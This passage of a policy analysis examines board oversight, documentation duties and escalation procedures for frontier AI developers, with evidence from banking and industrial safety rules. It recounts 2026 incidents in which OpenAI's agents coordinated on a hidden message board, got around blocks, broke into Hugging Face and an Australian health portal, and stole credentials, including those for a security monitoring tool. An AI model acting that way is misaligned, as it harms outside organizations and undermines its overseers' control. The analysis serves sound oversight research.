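OpenAI's board has since gained a roughly similar power. In September 2024 the company turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board oversight body. Senior management briefs the committee on major releases. The Decoder listed its members as Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo; retired general Paul Nakasone; and former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Altman had stepped down from the committee.

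In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in return for commitments about its Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) both confirm that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

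The table sets out the main commitments and their weak points.

| Commitment | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release | It expressly covers stopping a release, but not stopping a training run or internal use |
| A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | How far the right extends depends on the wording of that contract |
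| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission | The mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, which could also justify moving fast |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings | He receives what that board receives, so he can miss whatever management never tells it |
| Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board | All the others can still sit on both boards |
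| OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The attorney general gets a warning but no veto |

The first weak point matters most for misalignment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in internal evaluations, so halting a release would not have stopped them. The committee oversees safety practices in both model development and deployment, and one could read its power to require safety measures broadly enough to cover a training run. But the phrase "up to and including halting the release" may mean that halting a release is the strongest measure available. A court in San Francisco would have to settle any dispute over the California terms.

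There is no public evidence that the committee has ever used this power. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can request delays until the company meets certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development in the summer of 2026, and its explanation in *Path to Astra* (2026) does not mention the board or the committee. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra and attributed that decision to concerns among its researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

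Critics disagree about how much the commitments matter. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not for Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original plan. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the committee's power to halt releases. But he said in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors meant little, since the same people sat on both boards, apart from Kolter.

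Formally, this is an unusually strong safety power for a board committee. But because the committee's work is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it has ever delayed a model. A law could require such a committee to publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and blocked, which would reveal few trade secrets.

Other states could not easily copy the method. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was a nonprofit with charitable assets, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Google and Meta have no nonprofit parent, so a legislature would have to impose similar terms on them.

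### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the original plan, the share of directors the trust elects would grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trust elected the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It is not publicly known to have removed a director.

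The trustees' main power is to choose and replace directors, so they can't halt a model themselves. To stop a dangerous release, they would first have to learn about the danger, then persuade the directors or replace enough of them to change the decision, which takes time. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The arrangement is better suited to choosing cautious directors over several years than to stopping a release on short notice.

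### What US law already expects of directors

Directors of American companies have some duty to watch for serious risks. The leading cases come from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. In 1996 a Delaware judge reviewed a settlement involving Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He concluded that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal violations to their attention. He also thought that a claim that directors had failed in this duty might be the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

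Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that to hold directors liable, shareholders must show that the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Proof of carelessness or a bad outcome isn't enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a rare early success for a shareholder suing a company's directors. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers were repeatedly warned about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. The company answered that it had followed government regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court still let the case proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream,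 and the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it.

A Delaware court took the same approach to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular process for discussing it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

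Safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as to an ice cream maker, so a board that never discussed misalignment would be taking a legal risk. But courts look far more at whether a board has an oversight process than at how good that process is. When hackers used software from SolarWinds to reach its customers, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The board had given that job to a committee, which allegedly did not report to the full board for more than two years before the attack became public. A Delaware court still dismissed the case in 2022 because it found no bad faith and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

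Senate Bill 53 may make such a claim somewhat easier. California now penalizes a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so directors who knowingly let the company ignore the framework would be allowing it to break the law. Before the statute, a court could more easily have treated the same conduct as a risky business decision, which judges rarely second-guess.

This duty is poorly suited to protecting outsiders. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses, so the Boeing settlement money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims. Suppose a misaligned model does $500 million of damage to strangers, and the developer pays $20 million in compensation but earns $2 billion from the model. The shareholders would have little reason to sue over the directors' failure, because they would still have come out far ahead.

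Public officials can act for the outsiders instead. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its company over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has tested the allegations. The state did not have to show that OpenAI's shareholders had lost money, but like the shareholders of Boeing and Blue Bell, it sued only after the harm had occurred.

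### Evidence on required board duties

American banks offer the best test of whether a law can make boards more effective. After the financial crisis, rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen studied the effects in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2019). They compared changes in risk at banks that the law forced to create the committees or risk officer positions with changes at other banks over the same period. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which did not have to comply. Neither comparison showed that the committees or the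 risk officers reduced risk.

Dodd-Frank imposed risk committees on banks that had not chosen to have them, and those banks got no detectable benefit. This is discouraging, and because the law imposed the committees, the design is stronger than that of Ellul and Yerramilli's more favorable study of bank risk officers. One plausible explanation for the lack of benefit is that a law can create a committee more easily than it can give the committee the influence it needs to be useful.

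The result doesn't show that board committees are useless. Regulators were tightening many other rules for banks at the time, which could have hidden a small effect. Market measures of bank risk may also miss a committee's influence on rare disasters, which matter most in AI. And the banks' directors gained nothing like the power OpenAI's committee has to halt a particular product. Still, a legislature should not expect much from merely requiring AI developers to have a board risk committee.

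Criminal settlements provide another set of examples, because prosecutors sometimes drop or postpone charges if a company agrees to change how it is run. In *The Effect of Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements on Corporate Governance* (2014), Wulf Kaal and Timothy Lacine examined more than 200 such agreements from 1993 to 2013 and recorded the changes companies accepted, including new board duties, compliance programs and outside monitors. Their study establishes that authorities can write detailed governance duties for individual companies, but not that the companies broke fewer laws afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison would not settle that question, because prosecutors probably impose the heaviest duties on the worst offenders, who may improve partly because they were caught.

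### Can directors judge whether a model is safe?

Skeptics of board oversight are partly right that directors owe their loyalty to investors, who want products released, and that few directors could judge alignment evidence.

Directors' duty of loyalty still leaves them room to delay a product for safety. Courts rarely punish a board for an informed, good-faith decision to do so, since directors can reasonably believe that a disaster would hurt investors more than a delay. In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, directors must also balance investors' interests against those of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose. But in general only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock, or less in a large listed company, can sue to enforce that duty, so the people a misaligned model might harm can't. OpenAI has made a stricter commitment, which a state attorney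 general can enforce, that its directors will leave investors' interests out of safety decisions.

Even a strict duty wouldn't protect directors from the pressure that OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Those directors had no duty to investors, but they still gave in because the company could not function without its staff. Many employees own stock, so they have much the same interest in a fast release as outside investors. A statute that required the committee to block a release under stated conditions would help, because directors could then tell angry employees that the law required them to block it.

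Expertise is easier to supply. OpenAI's committee already has a chair who studies machine learning, and a legislature could require boards to have at least one such director and a budget for independent advisers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Independent experts would still have no proven alignment test, but they could notice if the team that built a model also graded it, or if the company had tested the model for a week when its agents would run for months.

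A default against release would reduce how much the directors have to judge for themselves. Suppose the company must give the committee a safety file 20 business days before a release. The file contains the test results, every unresolved warning sign, and separate opinions from the safety officer and the head of audit. The model stays unreleased unless the committee votes to approve it, so confusion or delay on the board would block the release. The directors would ask whether the file is complete, why the two opinions differ, and who has answered each warning, without having to decide whether the model is aligned.

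The published terms leave it unclear whether OpenAI already works this way. An "approval right" suggests that OpenAI needs the committee's consent before releasing a model, while a power to halt a release suggests that OpenAI can release it unless the committee objects. That difference could determine whether a doubtful model is released when directors meet occasionally and get most of their information from management.

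A default rule would also need to cover major training runs and extensive internal use, or the committee would see a model only after the company had been running it for months. Decisions about training and internal use are more frequent than releases, and a part-time committee could not review them all. It could set conditions in advance, such as working monitors and no unexplained severe alerts, and let a run continue only while the safety officer certifies that the conditions hold. The committee would then depend on staff to record what they know about the model and report bad news quickly.

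## What do written alignment research and escalation procedures add?

A board committee can weigh a warning only if staff have written it down and passed it on. A duty to document alignment research would make a developer record how its models might go wrong and what it has tried. An escalation procedure makes staff pass warnings on in the hours after a model does something it shouldn't. OpenAI needed both in July 2026, when the leaders handling its agents' takeover of an internal server did not know about the message board that the company's responders had traced eight days earlier.

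### What the record would contain

No current law or agreement requires developers to keep a record of their alignment research, so a legislature would have to specify what the record must contain. The table gives invented entries for a real hazard, agents facing tasks they cannot solve. OpenAI identified this hazard as a cause of the Hugging Face attack only afterward.

| Part of the record | Illustrative entry |
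|---|---|
| Failure modes considered | An agent that cannot finish its task may look for a way around its restrictions |
| Experiments run | We gave 200 agents an unsolvable task in a sealed environment, and 30 tried to reach outside systems |
| Negative results | Rewarding agents for admitting failure cut the attempts only from 30 to 28, which could be chance |
| Open doubts | The test lasted two hours, real runs last days, and these agents could not communicate |
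| Effect on a decision | The head of safety removed 40 unsolvable tasks and delayed the evaluation by a week |

The list of failure modes is useful partly because readers can see what it leaves out. It covered agents working alone but not agents working together, and a reader who noticed this could have asked about it before any of the agents built a message board.

Negative results matter because a developer that tries enough methods will eventually get a good result by luck. Suppose it tests 30 training methods, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful anyway. The chance that at least one looks successful is

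$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

If the developer reports only the success and leaves out the 29 failures, readers will think it has found a remedy instead of asking it to repeat the test.

The entry on how a finding affected a decision is the easiest to check, because an inspector can compare it with what the company did next. If a developer's researchers recorded dozens of findings in a year and none changed a test, a training run or a release, the most likely explanation is that nobody with authority was reading them.

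### How writing helps, and how it can backfire

People who have to write down an argument for safety often discover that they don't have one yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) announces a rewritten safety framework and credits the earlier versions with this kind of effect. The company built more accurate filters for dangerous content to meet its own written standard on chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and it concerns misuse, where engineers knew roughly what to build. A written standard for misalignment would make developers do the analysis, but they might still not find a remedy.

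Writing also lets people who weren't involved in a decision find mistakes in it. After Anthropic published the new policy in February 2026, readers noticed that its threshold for automated AI research could mean either that AI doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities or only that it doubled researchers' productivity. The company corrected the wording within six weeks, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). It has also set a nonbinding goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees or models.

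Finally, a written record provides evidence of whether a company kept its promises. In 2024 Anthropic compared its conduct with its policy and published four shortfalls, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, then lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. Outsiders can dispute this response only because Anthropic had written down both its policy and its failures to follow it.

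Written warnings can also hurt the researcher who wrote them, or her employer. If she writes in March that agents might attack outside systems, and they do so in July, a plaintiff can use her memo to show that the company knew of the risk. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack already alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. Cautious lawyers might therefore tell staff to raise such worries by phone, and researchers might avoid running the test at all. A company can also investigate through its lawyers, which in American courts can keep working papers confidential. OpenAI hired outside experts after the attack to assist its counsel, though this is ordinary practice after a breach and the company did publish a detailed report.

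There is some evidence that developers are less candid about findings that would burden them, though it comes from a company's own rules and not from lawsuits. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold. Declaring this would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A documentation duty can weaken this incentive by requiring reports on a fixed schedule. If a developer must write a report every three months, whatever it has found, the existence of a report reveals less.

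### How developers' written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study cited earlier, shows how much developers have been willing to put in writing. Researchers at SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the company, and weighted the four groups equally.

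Each criterion could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A policy got 0% if it never mentioned a practice, 50% if it described the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying that it "may".

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. On governance, Anthropic led with 49%, and Google DeepMind got 12%. The individual governance items varied much more:

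| Governance item | Best score | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75%, shared by six companies | xAI and Cohere at 10% |
| Escalation procedures | NVIDIA, 75% | Five companies at 10% or less, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
| People able to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |
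| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies at 10% or less |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Most of the others at 10% or less |

Most companies had described how they would make planned decisions about a model, but far fewer had described how they would handle a surprise.

A company that copied its competitors' best passage on every governance item would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis would score only 39%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers the plausible explanation that companies could already adopt audit units and risk committees, which other industries have had for decades, while nobody yet has mature methods for measuring many AI risks. If so, a law could require much better governance documents without waiting for better science.

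The scores measure what companies promised, which may differ from what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, even though its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. NVIDIA got the top score for escalation largely because it promised regular safety drills, but the researchers did not check whether it held any. OpenAI had the second-best policy overall, but its staff let several warnings pass in 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third.

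Written policies also change quickly. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### A commitment Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required matching safeguards if a model crossed a stated capability threshold, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

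Anthropic gave three connected reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. According to a RAND report, the highest level of protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, was impossible at the time. An Anthropic executive also told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

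The company replaced the pledge with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the company's honesty but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one earlier exchange, an Anthropic researcher scolded a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Sam Bowman of Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders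 could verify more of them.

Defenders also point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defense of the rewrite, makes this point but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first, then came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place promises it wouldn't keep. They still worry that competitors will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They add that if the problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

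That last argument strongly supports a legal duty. Anthropic withdrew the pledge mainly because its competitors were free to ignore it. A law that bound them too would remove that reason, although the thresholds would still be ambiguous.

California's law might not have held Anthropic to its pledge to pause in any case. The company publishes a separate framework to comply with the law, and SaferAI graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general could not have sued Anthropic for violating the framework by removing or breaking the pledge.

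The rewrite also dropped a commitment about misalignment, though this change was less noticed. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of one of its junior remote researchers. The document had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. This made it close to the record of alignment research that no law requires. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and no longer committed the company to writing such a case.

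A formal duty to document misalignment disappeared just as it was about to apply, but the practical loss was smaller. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports are supposed to explain why it decided to proceed with its models, including some that it uses only internally. The reports also appear on a schedule, so the company can't avoid writing one by deciding that a model falls just short of a threshold. But Anthropic assesses its own work, and the February version of its policy required outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports the company had heavily redacted. An April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and have a say in who conducts it.

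### From an alert to a decision

Policies like Anthropic's govern decisions that a company can plan for months. An escalation procedure has to work in the middle of the night. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor detects that an agent in a training run has reached a website it should have no way of reaching. A usable procedure might run like this:

| Time since the alert | Owner | What the owner must do | If nobody acts |
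|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Monitoring system | Page the on-call safety responder and save the logs | After 10 minutes, it pages a deputy |
| 30 minutes | On-call responder | Show that someone authorized the access, or pause the run | The system pauses the run |
| 4 hours | Head of safety | Read the logs and any earlier alerts, then confirm or lift the pause in writing | The run stays paused, and the safety officer takes over |
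| 24 hours | Safety officer | Tell the owner of any outside system the agent entered without permission | The security team sends a standard notice |
| 48 hours | Safety officer | Approve a restart in writing, with the cause, the repair and any remaining doubts | The run stays paused, and the case goes to the board committee |

A machine can detect the trigger, so nobody has to decide whether the model is misaligned before escalating. No owner is responsible for finishing the training run on time. The last column matters most because the most likely failure at 2 a.m. on a Saturday is that nobody makes a decision.

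Pausing by default loses time whenever an alarm is false. Two false alarms a week, each stopping the run for four hours, would take up 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5%. Twenty would take up nearly half, and the company would soon raise the threshold for alerts or teach its responders to dismiss them. The procedure therefore depends on an accurate monitor to trigger it.

The 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack works much like this one. The company also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, and it pages responders around the clock about the most severe alerts. In August 2026 the default pause still depended on people, since OpenAI was only beginning to build a tool to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page. It was also setting thresholds for intervening in a training run. Some behavior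 would require immediate containment, and some would require only changes before the next run.

### The record of 2026

OpenAI's agents entered other organizations' systems without permission in at least two incidents that summer. In June an agent researching Australian health spending got around repeated blocks on a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. Officials do not believe it saw anyone's medical records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the company was training its models to answer questions about health data at the time.

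| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Detection by OpenAI | Warning signs around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5; the attack itself on July 19–20 | Mid-August |
| Internal escalation | May: apparently not to incident leaders. June 27: on-call staff advised against stopping. July 5: incident leaders responded. July 19–20: teams across the company responded | No alert to escalate; a review of past activity found the access |
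| Notice to the affected organization | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI; July 21 by OpenAI | September 23, by Australia's prime minister |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared stolen credentials, found that they matched, and realized they might be investigating the same incident.

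OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal about 58 days after it happened, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. It then took about 26 more days to tell anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian* and TechCrunch, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

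The Australian side was also slow. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email on September 11 and told the country's cybersecurity authorities four days later. They did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack a day after it made the connection, but the victim had already announced the breach and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. In the Australian case, only the developer knew. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a deadline for telling victims would matter most when only the developer knows.

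Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look through their own records.

### Where a procedure would have changed the outcome

The easiest chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack came in late May, more than six weeks before it, when staff first saw the message board. A rule triggered by forbidden internet access would have forced someone to decide whether to stop. The rule might also have changed the models, since OpenAI found that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while the first board and the unintended internet access were available.

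On June 27, the responders had traced the alert to an evaluation, so they may have felt that they had dealt with it. A written procedure would have stopped the evaluation if it had required them to confirm that someone had authorized the activity, but not if it had only required them to find an explanation.

Cybersecurity evaluations complicate this because agents are assigned to attack things, so suspicious activity is expected. If the on-call staff had handled hundreds of harmless alerts like this one, stopping for each would have made the evaluations nearly impossible to run. The trigger for stopping would have to distinguish attacks on the practice targets from attacks on anything else. It would have applied to the June alert, since the agents were using shared company software to reach beyond their assignment.

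After the outage late on July 4, OpenAI needed a rule that anyone approving a restart must first read the earlier alerts on the same system. The person who approved the July 7 restart would then have learned from the June finding that the agents were cooperating.

The failure was mainly technical from July 8, when agents got back onto the internet, until the alert on July 19. The agents exploited flaws in third-party software that the software's developer did not know about, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding work. The attack on Hugging Face began and ended in those eleven days. No escalation procedure could have interrupted it, because no information about it reached anyone who could have used one.

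The alert came at 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19. At 2:43 p.m., agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and over the next two hours they gained deeper control of its systems. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come more than two hours before the theft. It would have had to cover every run that shared those systems, because the alert did not immediately reveal which agents were responsible. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened by then, but the episode shows that a procedure may have only a few hours to work, and a rule that gave managers until the next morning would have been too late to prevent the theft.

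In the Australian case, monitoring failed to detect the agent's access to the files, and a better escalation procedure would not have prevented that failure. A 24-hour notice rule could have cut almost four weeks from the delay that followed, letting the agency investigate sooner, but still nearly two months after the agent had read the files.

Much of this comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the three earlier warnings or the response on July 19. A review meant to test the company's decisions would have started in May. OpenAI (2026) said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's own investigation, but the committee's work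 is confidential.

OpenAI did stop work much faster in September, though by then it was under intense public pressure.

### When the normal route fails

An escalation procedure fails if the person responsible for the next step suppresses the warning, so employees need another route. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, that it would protect them from retaliation, and that complaints about the officer would go to the board. It also promised not to use contracts that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI's framework scored 25% on this item because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't include a promise to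 protect the people who used it.

Such a channel helps when an employee knows that something is wrong and her manager won't listen. It would probably have helped less in May 2026, when the people who saw the message board may not have realized how much it mattered.

A channel for reporting violations of a company's policy also becomes less useful when the company weakens the policy. Before February 2026, an Anthropic employee who saw the company train a model without the promised safeguards could have reported a broken commitment to pause. The policy no longer contains that commitment. California's required channel avoids this problem because it also accepts reports of a catastrophic danger, whether or not the company has broken a promise.

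## Have required management systems reduced harm in other industries?

Laws that require AI developers to manage their own hazards are too new to have produced much evidence of their effects. American factories, meat plants and chemical sites have had similar duties since the 1990s, and harm fell under several of those rules. It is harder to tell how much of the fall the rules caused, because most published figures have no comparison group.

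### Pollution planning in fourteen states

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not specify which equipment a plant had to install or how much it could release. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in these states with plants in other states to test whether requiring plants to plan changes what they do. Her data covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and included their reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database.

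A study like this compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that average releases fall from 100 tons to 60 at plants that have to plan, and from 100 tons to 75 at plants that don't. The law gets credit only for the difference between the two falls:

$$(100 - 60) - (100 - 75) = 15 \text{ tons}$$

The other 25 tons would probably have gone anyway, because of cheaper substitutes, federal rules or anything else that affected plants everywhere. (The figures are invented to show the method.)

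Bennear found that plants under the planning laws reduced their total releases by more than other plants did. Plants under the laws were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less toxic waste instead of treating it afterward. This makes the main result more believable because it suggests how the extra reduction happened.

The study has weaknesses. States chose whether to pass these laws, and a state that was becoming stricter about pollution may also have been putting pressure on its plants in other ways. Total weight is a crude measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Plants also report their own releases, so some of the fall in reported pounds may reflect changes in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar programs, found that when states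 made pollution easier to monitor, reported releases could go up or down, depending on how well regulators could verify the reports.

The benefit may not last either. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of 14 experts for the US National Academies, warns that the effect of such rules can be hard to sustain, citing Bennear's study among others. A new duty makes managers look at problems they had ignored, and they fix the easy ones. Planning at some firms then becomes a paperwork exercise.

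Even so, this is the best evidence that requiring a firm to plan can change its conduct when the law lets the firm decide what the plan contains.

### A law that required plans but not action

Massachusetts tested an especially weak version of the duty. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act required large users of toxic chemicals to trace each chemical through the plant and write a plan for using less. Regulators asked only for a good-faith and reasonable effort to identify and evaluate the options. A state-authorized planner had to certify the plan, but the company did not have to carry it out. The plans were also confidential, so neighbors could not shame a company for ignoring its plan.

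About 80% of the facilities in one survey nevertheless said they had carried out at least some of their projects. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the state at least partly credited the law for a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in toxic emissions.

None of these numbers shows what would have happened without the law. Emissions fell faster in Massachusetts than nationally, but they also fell faster than average in many other New England states, which had no comparable program. The survey relied on facilities' own reports. Its 80% figure would also include a company that planned ten projects and finished only the cheapest.

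Still, many companies reported taking action even though they faced no penalty for doing nothing. The most likely reason is that some of the projects paid for themselves, for example by reducing the amount of solvent a factory had to buy. An AI developer would gain much less from postponing a profitable release when the evidence that it is safe is weak, and a Massachusetts-style law would let the developer list postponement as an option and then reject it.

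### Hazard analysis in food processing

The rule that makes each meat plant find and control its own points of contamination is part of a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). If a plant misses a limit it has set, such as a minimum cooking temperature, it must find and correct the cause, keep unsafe food off the market and record what it did.

US regulators put this system into effect for seafood, meat and poultry in 1997 and 1998. The Department of Agriculture sampled meat for *Salmonella* before and after the change and found reductions of roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria. The combined incidence of these illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

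If the rules caused even part of that decline, they did a great deal of good, since the agency estimated at the time that unsafe food made 76 million Americans ill each year and killed about 5,000. But the figures for the decline only compare before and after, and Coglianese and Lazer caution that they do not control for other causes. In particular, the department introduced limits on *Salmonella* along with its planning rule, so plants may have cleaned up because inspectors were testing the meat rather than because they had written plans.

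The early enforcement record makes the planning rule look even weaker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees seafood, could inspect each processor only once a year. An inspector chose one product line, usually a risky one, but about half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. For the rest of the year, the agency relied on the company's own records. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it, although the agency found that sanitary practices had improved.

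Meat and poultry plants should have been easier to supervise because the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but these inspectors had learned to examine carcasses by sight and smell. They could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said it could take them up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. If a company changed its process in the meantime, its new plan would also have to wait for review.

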